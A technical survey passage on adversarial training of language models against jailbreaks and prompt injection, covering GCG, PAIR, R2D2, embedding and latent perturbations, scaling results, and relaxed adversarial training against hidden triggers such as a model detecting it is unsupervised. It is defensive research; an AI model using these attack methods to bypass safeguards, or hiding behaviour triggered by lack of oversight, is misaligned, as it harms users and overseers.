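$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\max_{s \in V^{\le n}} -\log\big(1 - f_\theta(t \mid s)\big)\Big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log f_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

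Here *t* is a harmful reply, *s* is any string of up to *n* tokens from the vocabulary *V*, and *f* gives the probability that the model writes *t* after reading *s*. The "max" picks the string that makes the harmful reply most likely. The first term is zero when no string can produce the reply and grows as the reply becomes more likely. The second term is ordinary training, where *x* is a harmless request and *y* is a good answer to it.

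The first term has no original input to stay close to. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a benchmark for attacks and defences on language models, conclude that training on jailbreaks therefore restricts what the model can output, whereas training on images makes a network smoother, so that neighbouring inputs get the same answer.

If the right response to every attack is a refusal, a model can bring the first term to zero by refusing everything. The second term is there to prevent this. Training an image classifier on CIFAR-10 can't settle on a single answer in the same way, because a network that answers "cat" to every picture is wrong nine times in ten.

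Some text tasks resemble image classification more closely. In spam filtering, for example, each email has a known correct label, and a tester can limit the attacker to ten extra tokens. Madry's formula then applies, except that the attacker chooses among strings instead of choosing an image perturbation δ.

### The price of one text attack

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, compared how much computation the "max" step, the search for an attack, takes on images and on text. On images, even strong versions of adversarial training use fewer than ten gradient steps per attack. For text, they used GCG, an automated attack that Andy Zou and colleagues had published that year. Optimising one attack took 500 steps and 513,000 evaluations spread over two models, or about 256,500 per model and 513 per model at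 each step.

A gradient step takes about three times as much computation as an evaluation, because it runs the network forwards and then backwards, and the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Ten gradient steps therefore take about as much computation as 30 evaluations, and the text attack needs about 8,500 times that. Jain and colleagues put the gap at five to six orders of magnitude, which fits a comparison with image attacks that need only a single gradient.

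Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre processor, to produce one GCG attack on a model with 7 billion parameters. If a developer followed the image recipe literally, with eight fresh attacks per update, a short run of 500 updates would require 4,000 attacks. Generating them would take about 1,333 processor-hours, not counting the training itself.

A limit on how far an attacker may alter the text has little point, because nobody inspects prompts for suspicious changes, so Jain and colleagues suggested limiting the number of model evaluations instead. Under such a limit, a defence that makes attacks require a hundred times as much computation has some value, even if an attacker with unlimited computing power would get through. However, the amount of computation required depends on the search methods available at the time, and they accepted that a better method might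 soon remove the defence's advantage.

### People as the search procedure

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had already paid people to search for attacks instead of automating the search. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used a deliberately simple task. A language model added one sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt, and a classifier with 304 million parameters blocked any continuation in which a character got hurt. Injury stood in for a catastrophe that must never happen. Redwood Research later explained that it had originally aimed for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced a continuation involving injury.

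The team trained a first classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets of fan fiction and then ran three rounds of attack. In the first round, contractors wrote 1,492 training examples by hand, most of them aimed at getting a description of an injury past the classifier. In the second, the team used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to paraphrase successful attacks, which added 12,514 examples. In the third, contractors wrote 4,904 more with software that suggested edits. After each round the team trained a new classifier, replacing some of the original snippets with the new ones so that the total stayed the same.

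With the software, contractors needed 13 minutes on average to fool the first classifier and 26 minutes to fool the last. Without it, the averages were 20 and 44 minutes. The last classifier took about twice as long to fool, so a slightly more patient attacker could still succeed.

Adversarial training showed no gain on ordinary stories. In a random sample containing 2,447 injurious snippets, the first classifier missed two and the adversarially trained ones missed two or three. They missed so few because the team set a very strict threshold, blocking any snippet with an injury score above roughly 0.2%. As a result, all four classifiers also rejected about a quarter of the harmless snippets. Human raters still found the filtered continuations about as good as the unfiltered ones. The rejections did almost no damage to the stories because the language model could write another continuation,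 whereas a chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless questions would be a much worse product.

In Redwood's own retrospective, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, dmz (2022) wrote that the project fell well short of its target. Random sampling still found failures, adversarial training had not made them rarer, and some of the remaining ones were highly egregious. Redwood Research also added a note to its first announcement, calling the tone "overly positive" for "somewhat weak results". But dmz did not claim a negative result, because poor training choices could explain the outcome. The classifier was also small, and Ziegler and colleagues expected a larger one to do substantially better, but not to change the situation qualitatively.

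### Old attack prompts in place of a search

Jain and colleagues tried a substitute that needed less computation. They took harmful prompts that people had written during tests at the AI company Anthropic and mixed them into the ordinary instruction data for LLaMA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, so that one training example in five was a harmful prompt. They trained the model to answer these prompts with a stock refusal, and in a more aggressive version they also trained it away from the harmful reply recorded in the dataset.

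The aggressive version made the models unusable. When one prompt in five was harmful, the model answered most instructions by repeating "cannot" or "harm". With one in ten or one in twenty, it repeated a single token for almost every prompt, and Jain and colleagues did not report robustness figures for it. The loss is probably part of the reason. They trained the model to increase −log *f* for the harmful reply, which has no upper limit. Even after the reply has become practically impossible, training can still increase this value by making the reply even less likely, which can damage everything else the model has learned.

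The table shows the results of the simple version. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's. The last two columns show the share of harmful requests the model answered. Alpaca is the model in the first row.

| Training | AlpacaEval | Asked plainly | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, ordinary instructions only | 48.51% | 95% | 96% |
| LLaMA, with harmful prompts mixed in | 44.97% | 94% | 96% |
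| Alpaca, 500 further steps with harmful prompts | 47.39% | 89% | 95% |

Attack success stayed at 95–96%. This is weak evidence about adversarial training itself, because no attacker searched for attacks on the model while it trained. Jain and colleagues acknowledged this and called their method only approximately adversarial. The middle column also shows that the trained models still answered about nine in ten harmful requests with no attack attached, so they had hardly learned to refuse.

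The figures are also rough, because Jain and colleagues counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. Mazeika and colleagues found that this kind of scoring agreed with human judgements on 70% of replies, compared with 93% for a classifier built for the purpose.

### R2D2

Mazeika and colleagues put a real search back into the loop with a method they named Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense, or R2D2. To make it affordable they borrowed an idea from fast adversarial training on images, which is to keep old attacks and improve them instead of starting afresh each time. They maintained a pool of 180 attack texts and repeated three operations 500 times:

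1. Draw eight texts from the pool.
2. Run five steps of the GCG search on each against the current model, and put the results back.
3. Update the model on these eight texts and on a batch of ordinary conversations.

After every 50 updates they reset a fifth of the pool, to keep the attacks varied. The loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\big(1 - f_\theta(t \mid s)\big) \;-\; \log f_\theta(r \mid s) \;+\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

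The first part lowers the probability of the harmful reply *t*, the second raises the probability of a fixed refusal *r*, and the third is the usual loss on the ordinary conversations. If the model gives the harmful reply a probability of 40%, the first part is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. At 1% it is 0.01 and can barely fall further, whereas the loss in Jain's aggressive version would have kept pushing the probability down.

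The run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours, about a tenth of the 1,333 that fresh attacks would have needed. But an average place in the pool is selected about 22 times and so gets about 111 search steps, some of which are lost when the pool is reset. The model therefore trains on weaker attacks than it later faces.

GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against the model trained with R2D2, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% against two sizes of Llama 2 Chat, previously the most robust models. R2D2 also lowered the success rate of every other attack in the benchmark, compared with the same kind of model trained without it. The gains were smaller against the attacks least like GCG, including PAIR and TAP, in which another language model writes the prompts. Averaged over all attacks, the R2D2 model ranked third in robustness, behind both Llama 2 models, which had not been trained against GCG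 in this way.

Later in 2024, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion reported in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* that attacks adapted to R2D2 succeeded on 100% of the harmful requests they tried. The 5.9% is therefore best read as the result of one attack at one strength, much like the figures for image defences that a better-suited attack defeated.

### What a larger model buys

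R2D2 was a single model. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) varied model size, the amount of adversarial training and the attacker's computing power. Most of the experiments used classification tasks, where a program can check every answer and even tiny models can be tested. The accuracies in the table are for the smallest and largest Pythia models, before any attack.

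| Task | What the model decides | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| Helpful | Which of two conversations is more helpful | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Harmless | Which of two conversations is more harmless | 59.4% | 68.8% |
| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords are identical | 99.5% | 99.5% |
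| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 87.6% | 96.0% |

Pythia is a family of ten open models of increasing size, all trained on the same text. Howe and colleagues replaced the output layer with a two-way classifier, after which the models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The second family, Qwen2.5, is newer and ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. On a seventh task, StrongREJECT, chat versions of Qwen2.5 generated free-form replies to harmful requests, and another model evaluated the replies.

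The attacker could add a few tokens to the end of the input, chosen by GCG, by a second automated attack called BEAST, or at random as a baseline. An attack counted as successful only if the model had been right beforehand, so the low accuracy on Helpful, for example, does not by itself make a model look fragile.

Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On WordLength, size made no difference. Results for the Qwen2.5 classifiers were similarly mixed.

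The exception was StrongREJECT, where every increase in size made the Qwen2.5 models harder to attack. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the chat models' existing safety training, from which larger models seem to learn more. Mazeika and colleagues had found no such trend in six families of models between 7 and 70 billion parameters, although robustness differed greatly between families. Both results may be right, since they cover different sizes. Neither supports the idea that larger models become robust without being trained for it.

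Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers adversarially. In each round they attacked 200 examples with GCG, added the attacked versions to a growing pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean examples usually stayed the same or improved.

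These results are better than any achieved against jailbreaks, and the set-up probably explains much of the difference. The tasks have known answers, and the attacker may add only a few tokens in a fixed place. This restores two of the four conditions that Madry's formula needs, and the method works much as it does on images even though the input is still text. That suggests discrete tokens are a smaller obstacle than the open-ended goals and unlimited prompts of a jailbreak. The results call for some caution, because a slow search for attacks also makes the defence look stronger than it is.

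Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer attacked examples, to reach a given level of robustness. They needed more compute to get there, however, because each round takes far more. The largest Pythia model has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the compute needed to process a token grows in proportion. A large model is therefore the better choice only when attack examples are scarcer than compute. A large model that began with an advantage kept it during training but did not extend it.

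### When attacker and defender both spend more

The attacker's side was more regular than the defender's. For models with and without adversarial training, success rose smoothly with the amount of computation spent on the attack. Howe and colleagues describe the relation with a straight line:

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\,\log_{10}\kappa + b$$

Here ρ is the attack success rate and κ is the computation used. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, and the slope *a* measures how much the attacker gains by using more computation. Suppose *a* is 0.5, a made-up value, and an attack works 10% of the time (odds of 1 to 9). Using a hundred times the computation multiplies the odds by ten, to 10 to 9, so the attack works 53% of the time. The success rate on such a curve is never zero, and a figure like 2% means little without knowing how much computation the attacker used.

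Attacking a larger model always takes more compute, because every query does. To compare sizes fairly, Howe and colleagues often expressed attack compute as a fraction of the compute originally used to train the model. On Spam, attacks using 0.0001% of that compute succeeded 50% of the time against Pythia before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the original training compute, attacks with the same budget succeeded less than 10% of the time.

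They measured how much compute an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate, and how that amount grows as the defender trains for longer. At every model size, the attacker's requirement grew proportionally more slowly than the defender's compute. If the slope on a logarithmic plot were 0.5, for instance, a defender who quadrupled training compute would only force the attacker to use twice as much. If both double their compute, the attacker benefits more.

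More hopefully, the same plot shows the whole curve shifting in the defender's favour as models grew. Howe and colleagues argue that if this continues, attacking a sufficiently large, adversarially trained model could eventually take more compute than defending it.

That is a long extrapolation from tasks such as sorting spam. The slopes were even worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. The curves also hold the attack methods fixed, whereas image defences have usually been broken by better attacks that needed no larger budget. In the defender's favour, a developer trains the model once to protect every later conversation, while an attacker must repeat the work for each new input. The point at which both sides spend the same amount is therefore not a natural target for either.

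Scaling has been studied for longer in image models, where more data and larger networks reliably raise robust accuracy. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) measured how robustness on CIFAR-10 grows with the computation spent on adversarial training. Howe and colleagues report that both this group and Debenedetti and colleagues, in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), concluded that scale alone is not a full solution, which fits the stalled leaderboard.

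Image researchers measure the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under attack, while Howe and colleagues measure how much compute an attack needs. In their optimistic scenario, breaking a model comes to require a large amount of compute. The share of inputs that can be broken does not have to fall to zero in this scenario, and the image results are a reason to doubt that it would.

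### Attacks of a kind not used in training

In 2019 Daniel Kang and colleagues, and separately Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh, found that training an image network against one kind of perturbation often leaves it vulnerable to others. The failure against rotations that Engstrom and colleagues measured is an extreme case of this.

Howe and colleagues ran the most systematic tests on text. Classifiers trained against GCG also resisted a GCG search with twice as many steps as any used in training. At every model size, they also resisted BEAST, though it is a weaker attack than GCG. Training on a weak attack gave poor protection against a strong one. After training on random tokens, GCG's success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models improved less. Howe and colleagues suspect that the small models had learned a crude rule about odd endings, which did not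 help models that were already past that stage.

They also moved the attack, which had always come at the end of the input during training. When the added tokens were nine tenths of the way through the text, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved slowly or not at all. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. A person would hardly notice the difference between an attack at the start of an email and one at the end, but for these models it was close to a new problem. They ran the test with tokens at the beginning only once per model because of its cost, but the result agrees with what Gupta and colleagues found about the position of misleading hints.

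The earlier projects fit the same pattern. At Redwood, training on handwritten and paraphrased attacks also slowed down contractors who used the editing software to write attacks, so the three kinds of attack had something in common. Attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so the training had removed some weaknesses without adding many new ones. R2D2 did best against GCG and similar attacks, and improved less against fluent prompts.

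So adversarial training seems to generalize on text about as well as it does on images. It protects against weaker and closely related attacks, but less so against attacks of a different kind from those used in training. In larger models it covers a somewhat wider range of attacks, which is one of the more encouraging findings. But a narrow range is a bigger problem for a chatbot than for an image classifier, because a jailbreaker can use any text.

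Mazeika and colleagues suggest training on several dissimilar attacks at once. This multiplies the work of a search that is already slow. That is one reason developers also perturb embeddings during training, which takes much less computation, and why a later method, MixAT, combines text attacks with embedding perturbations. Developers of agents also use adversarial training against prompt injection.

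### What the training costs harmless users

There is less evidence on over-refusal than on attacks. Jain and colleagues noted that training on harmful prompts alone soon produces a model that refuses everything, so they mixed in ordinary instructions. Mazeika and colleagues reported that R2D2 scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of general knowledge and conversation, against 6.5 for Mistral 7B Instruct, a model built on the same base. They took this as a sign that R2D2 had kept its general performance. The loss is modest, but the two models differ in more than the adversarial training, and MT-Bench's ordinary questions are unlikely to show whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound suspicious.

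Howe's classifiers kept their accuracy on clean data, but in their tasks the correct label varied among the attacked examples. A spam filter that labeled every email with a strange ending "spam" would get the attacked genuine emails wrong. Training against jailbreaks doesn't penalize a chatbot for refusing every strange-looking prompt, because refusal is the correct response to every attack.

The kind of attack used in training probably matters as well. GCG usually produces gibberish, and a model can learn to refuse requests with gibberish attached while barely affecting ordinary users, who seldom write any. If R2D2 partly learned this rule, that would explain both the small drop in its MT-Bench score and its weaker protection against fluent prompts. Fluent attacks look much more like legitimate requests, so training against them should cause more over-refusal, as it did when Irpan and colleagues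 trained Gemini on written jailbreaks.

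## Adversarial training on perturbations inside the model

Searching for text attacks is slow because each change has to replace a whole token. The numbers in an embedding, like the colour values of a pixel, can change by any small amount. A developer who attacks the embeddings instead of the text can therefore add a perturbation δ to them, limit its size and follow the gradient to a strong attack in about ten steps, as with images.

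Chatbot users can't type perturbed embeddings, so training on them is useful mainly if it also protects against text attacks, and there is no obvious reason why it should. The best-known experiments move each embedding by 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length. Two unrelated embeddings of equal length are typically about 1.4 lengths apart, so this shift is far too small to turn one word into another, whereas a text attack can add dozens of new words.

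### One training step

Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), tested whether the protection extends to text. Others had already perturbed embeddings when training BERT, an older kind of language model, but mostly to improve its ordinary accuracy. Xhonneux and colleagues wanted chat models to resist jailbreaks. Each of their training examples consists of a harmful request *x*, a harmful reply *ŷ* and a safe reply *y*, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." One step of their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), goes as follows:

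1. Turn the request into embeddings and add a perturbation δᵢ to each one.
2. Compute the gradient of log *f*(*ŷ* | *x* + δ), which tells for every number in δ whether raising it would make the harmful reply more likely.
3. Move every number a small step in the direction that does so.
4. Shorten any δᵢ that has become longer than the limit ε.
5. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 4, update the model's weights to lower the loss.

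This is almost the search that Madry and colleagues used on images. The main difference is that the image attack makes the correct answer less likely, while this one makes one particular wrong answer more likely. The loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAT}} = -\log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) \;+\; \log f_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta) \;-\; \log f_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)$$

The first makes the refusal more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful reply less likely. The third is ordinary training on harmless conversations, where *x*ᵤ is the request and *y*ᵤ is a good answer.

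Suppose that under attack the model gives the refusal a probability of 30% and the harmful reply 40%. The first two terms are then 1.20 and −0.92, which add up to 0.28. If training changes the probabilities to 90% and 1%, the terms become 0.11 and −4.61, and the sum falls to −4.50. The sum would keep falling as the probability of the harmful reply dropped to 0.1% and below. A loss with no lower limit may have helped ruin the models in the more aggressive experiment by Jain and colleagues, so Xhonneux and colleagues added cut-offs that shrink a term's gradient to a thousandth of its size once the term passes a set value. They also tried the bounded version from R2D2 but could not get a model that was both robust and useful.

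Their second method, CAPO, avoids the problem differently. It adapts preference training, in which a model learns to favour one answer over another without moving too far from its original behaviour:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAPO}} = \Big(m - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2, \qquad m = \log\frac{f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat y \mid x)}$$

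θ₀ stands for the weights before training. The margin *m* measures how much more the trained model favours the refusal under attack than the original model did without one. If β is 0.25, the target for *m* is 2, and the loss reaches zero when the odds of a refusal over the harmful reply are *e*², or about 7.4, times the original odds. A larger margin raises the loss again, so CAPO doesn't need harmless conversations to keep the model from refusing everything.

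Xhonneux and colleagues counted passes through the network and estimated that finding one attack for R2D2 takes about 128 times as much computation as finding one in embedding space, and that R2D2's whole training run takes at least 299 times as much as training on embedding-space attacks.

### Results against text attacks

The table gives the success rates of two attacks, GCG, which adds tokens to a request, and PAIR, which rewrites the request, against four of the five trained models. Each rate comes from 40 harmful requests, so one request changes it by 2.5 percentage points.

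| Model | GCG, before | GCG, CAT | GCG, CAPO | PAIR, before | PAIR, CAT | PAIR, CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70% | 5% | 17.5% | 27.5% | 15% | 0% |
| Phi-3-mini 3.8B | 25% | 5% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% | 17.5% | 20% | 90% | 77.5% | 7.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5% | 5% | not tested | 10% | 0% | not tested |

Training on perturbed embeddings did reduce the success of text attacks, although the perturbations were so small that this had been in doubt. On Mistral, CAT helped much less against PAIR than against GCG, and on Phi-3-mini it didn't help against PAIR at all. CAPO did well against both attacks. On the fifth model, Zephyr 7B, GCG never succeeded after CAT. The paper's text gives PAIR's success rate on that model as 10%, compared with 40% against R2D2, but its chart shows 0% and 60%.

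The perturbations themselves seem to matter, since Gemma became no more robust when Xhonneux and colleagues trained it with the CAPO loss but without any attack. A search of one step instead of ten gave similar robustness but left the model slightly less useful. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest testing models with embedding attacks because they are faster. But all the models in that comparison were versions of Gemma, and the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that there were only about four.

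They also found a flaw in how researchers measured usefulness. Safety tests usually wrap the prompt in a chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the model's, while knowledge tests such as MMLU often leave the template out. A model can then score well on both even if it refuses nearly everything in a real chat. With the template on, R2D2 answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless requests such as "Tell me a story". But it answered "Could you please tell me a story?", so it had partly learned to refuse commands rather than harmful content. This confirms the suspicion that R2D2's small drop on MT-Bench understated its loss of usefulness. The Zephyr model trained with CAT answered 97.5% of the same requests, but Phi-3-mini fell from 97.5% to 65% after CAT, and Mistral from 100% to about 64% after CAPO.

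Later tests have been less favourable. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, attacked CAT and CAPO models again, also with 40 requests. On Llama 2, GCG succeeded 30% of the time against a published CAT model and 32.5% of the time against one they trained themselves. It also succeeded 32.5% of the time against Llama 2 with no defence, so CAT gave almost no protection, whereas in the original paper it had reduced GCG's success rate to 5%. GCG never succeeded against CAPO on Llama 2, but on Mistral it succeeded against CAPO 55% of the time, compared with 20% in the original paper. Chance alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large, so the attack or training settings probably differed.

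### Perturbing the hidden layers

A language model processes its embeddings through dozens of layers, and an attack can start at any of them. Researchers had already perturbed the hidden layers of image networks. Stephen Casper and colleagues extended this method to language models in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), hoping it would help against failures the developer had not anticipated. Early layers mostly represent a text's wording and later ones more its meaning, so a small change in a later layer may correspond to many different wordings.

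In Casper and colleagues' version the attack is untargeted, which means that it makes the desired answer less likely without aiming at any particular alternative. The model may then produce harmful text or merely nonsense. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, aimed the attack at the harmful reply instead:

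$$\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta^*),\, y\big), \qquad \delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta),\, \hat y\big)$$

Here *h* is the part of the network before the attacked layer and *g* is the part after it. The search on the right finds the δ that makes the harmful reply *ŷ* most likely, and the training on the left makes the safe reply *y* likely despite δ. In practice, the attack targeted four evenly spaced layers at once and perturbed only the prompt's activations.

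They added this to refusal training, which teaches a model to prefer refusals over harmful replies without using attacks. The table gives attack success rates on Llama 3 8B. The last column shows the results of perturbing both the embeddings and the hidden layers. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's reply, and a many-shot attack uses a very long prompt.

| Attack | Before | Refusal training | With both kinds of perturbation |
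|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Refusal training alone produced much of the improvement, although PAIR succeeded more often against the refusal-trained model than against the original. Adding the perturbations improved robustness to all four attacks. It lowered MMLU accuracy from 63.9% to 61.3% and barely affected the share of harmless requests that the model answered. The Llama 3 experiment added both kinds of perturbation together, so the effect of perturbing the hidden layers can't be separated out. On Llama 2, Sheshadri and colleagues tested embedding perturbations separately and found that also perturbing the hidden layers improved average robustness a little further.

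The Llama 2 run used over 700 times fewer passes through the network than R2D2, but only about 36 times fewer processor-hours. The processor-hours ratio is closer to what a developer would save. Sheshadri and colleagues also managed to break the Llama 3 model by hand, though they found it relatively difficult.

### MixAT and a heavier weight on hard examples

CAT's weak results against PAIR suggest that small shifts around the original wording miss attacks that rewrite the whole request. Csaba Dékány and colleagues addressed this in *MixAT* (2025) by combining the two kinds of training. They used a language model to paraphrase harmful requests, then perturbed the embeddings of the paraphrases. Paraphrasing moves a request far from its original wording, and the gradient search covers the area around each paraphrase. Generating the paraphrases doesn't require a long search like GCG's, so training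 takes about as long as with CAT.

MixAT also came with a stricter test, which counts a request as broken if any of several attacks succeeds. Researchers measure robust accuracy on images in a similar way. Dékány and colleagues reported that fewer than 20% of requests were broken with MixAT, compared with more than 50% with earlier defences.

Zhang and colleagues left the attacks alone and changed how training combines their losses. CAT and MixAT average the loss over all examples, which can hide a few requests on which the model still fails badly. Their method, WARDEN, gives more weight to the examples with the highest loss:

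$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \lambda r + (\lambda+\kappa)\,\log\, \mathbb{E}_i\big[e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\big]$$

*L*ᵢ is the loss on example *i* under attack, *r* limits how far the weights can differ from equal weights, and κ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable. Suppose two examples have losses of 1 and 3. If λ + κ is 10, the harder example gets 55% of the weight, which is close to a plain average. If λ + κ is 1, it gets 88%. The method can recompute λ at every step, which worked better than fixing it in advance. WARDEN therefore moves partway from Madry's average over examples to a worst case over them, in addition to the worst case over perturbations that both use.

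WARDEN lowered CAPO's average attack success rate on Mistral from 44% to 21%, and the model still answered 95% of harmless requests. On Zephyr, the rate fell from 23% to 12%, but the share of harmless requests answered dropped from 97.5% to 47.5%. WARDEN also lowered MixAT's rate on Zephyr from 1.25% to zero, without any such loss. Zhang and colleagues tested direct requests, jailbreaks written by people, GCG and another automated attack. They did not test PAIR, which had been CAT's weak point, or an attack designed against WARDEN.

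### Why small shifts might protect against text

Part of the answer may lie in how embeddings connect inputs to the rest of the network. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) proved a result about a much simpler model. Its prompt is a list of examples of an unknown linear rule, such as 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, followed by a new input, such as 4. The model has to infer the rule and answer 12. A matrix turns each example's input into an embedding.

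During training, the attacker shifts the embeddings of the examples by at most ε. At test time, the attacker alters the inputs of the last few examples, to represent a jailbreak added to the end of a prompt. Fu and Wang proved an upper bound on the model's error under the test attack, and the bound falls as ε increases. In this setting, training on shifted embeddings gives a better guarantee against an attacker who can only change the input.

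The embedding matrix determines how far a change to the input moves its embedding. If the matrix stretches a certain direction by a factor of three, an attacker who changes an input by 0.1 in that direction moves its embedding by 0.3. Training covers that move only if its ε is at least 0.3. The stretching factors are the singular values of the matrix, and the bound is best when none of them is very large or very small. Fu and Wang therefore modified CAT to penalize variance among the singular values. They report a better balance between robustness and usefulness in experiments with six real language models and six jailbreak attacks.

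The proof assumes that an attacker can make small changes to the inputs, as with pixels, so it omits the difficulty of text, where an attacker has to jump from one word to another. The model in the proof is also a single linear layer, and lowering the upper bound on its error doesn't guarantee that the error itself falls. The result makes CAT's success less surprising, but it doesn't explain why a model trained on 5% shifts should recognise a harmful request that PAIR has completely rewritten.

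### A contrary result on prompt injection

In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (October 2026) also tried embedding attacks, but gave up on them in favor of attacks written as text by another language model. They were training models to resist prompt injection and wanted to see whether embedding attacks could do the job with less computation. They inserted ten extra embeddings into text containing an injected instruction, and adjusted the embeddings for five or ten steps to make the model obey the injection. Then they trained Llama 3.1 8B to ignore it. The table gives the share of injections that succeeded after this training.

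| Position of the ten embeddings | Five steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random gaps in the injection | 7.0% | 4.4% |
| Between two sentences | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| End of the injection | 4.4% | 2.2% |

Without a defence, the attack success rate was 98.1%. Plain training on fixed, prewritten injections lowered it to 1.8%, a lower rate than any of the six versions trained with embedding attacks achieved. Some of those six versions also damaged the model. The version with ten attack steps and the embeddings placed between sentences scored 25.9% on a hard knowledge test, compared with 46.7% after plain training.

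The choice of test explains part of the disagreement with Xhonneux and colleagues. They tested with GCG and PAIR, which search for a new attack on each model, while all the figures in the table are for fixed injections built from templates. The plain training used much the same kind of injection, so its 1.8% comes from a test that closely resembled the training data. Adaptive attacks on the same model succeeded between 84.6% and 95.1% of the time. Chen and colleagues did not run adaptive attacks on the six embedding versions, so nobody knows whether these would have resisted them better or worse than the plainly trained model.

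The attacks used in training also differed. CAT shifts every embedding in the request by a limited amount, whereas Chen and colleagues inserted ten new embeddings that started out as common words such as "the" and "of". A model could learn to ignore such an odd cluster without learning much about real injections. Ten steps gave lower rates than five in all three positions, which suggests that the search was too weak. A longer search might have lowered the rates further, but more steps also did more damage to the model's other abilities.

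A third difference is the training objective. Chen and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which compares the trained model with the original model's response to the same injected text. They argue elsewhere in the paper that this is a mistake, because the original model obeys injections and the comparison keeps the trained model close to that behaviour. CAPO instead uses the original model's response to the unattacked prompt, and Xhonneux and colleagues found that training in the DPO setting became unstable when the original model also received the attack. The objective can't be the whole explanation, since the plain text training also used DPO and still reached 1.8%.

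Finally, resisting jailbreaks and resisting injections are different tasks. A jailbreak is a request for something harmful, and a model can resist it by detecting the harmful subject behind unusual wording. An injected instruction is often harmless, such as a request to write an anagram, and the model has to ignore it because of where it appears. Shifting embeddings changes how the model processes the words but not where they come from, so this kind of training may suit jailbreaks better, though that is speculation for now. A fair comparison would require training against injections with CAPO's loss and limited shifts of the injection's own embeddings, then testing the result with adaptive attacks.

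### Failures that no known input reveals

Perturbing hidden layers might also help with failures that may occur only on inputs a developer cannot produce during training, however long the search. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in essays on worst-case performance in 2018 and 2019 that a model can behave well on every input its developers try and still do something catastrophic on a rare input after release. He wanted training methods that rule this out for all inputs. This is a weaker demand than the one image researchers make, since it allows ordinary mistakes on strange inputs as long as the model never causes a catastrophe. Redwood Research tried to meet a small version of this demand with its injury classifier.

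Ordinary adversarial training can't fully meet it, because the attacker has to present an actual input. The usual example is a model that misbehaves only when it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. No attacker can write that prompt today, but if somebody found the factors later, the model could easily recognise them by multiplying them. More realistic triggers are evidence that a certain date has passed or that the model is no longer under supervision.

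Christiano suggested letting the attacker describe an input instead of producing it. Evan Hubinger developed this proposal in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). The attacker offers a description α, such as "the prompt contains the factors of RSA-2048", and an overseer estimates a penalty:

$$\text{penalty} = P(\alpha) \times P(\text{unacceptable behaviour} \mid \alpha)$$

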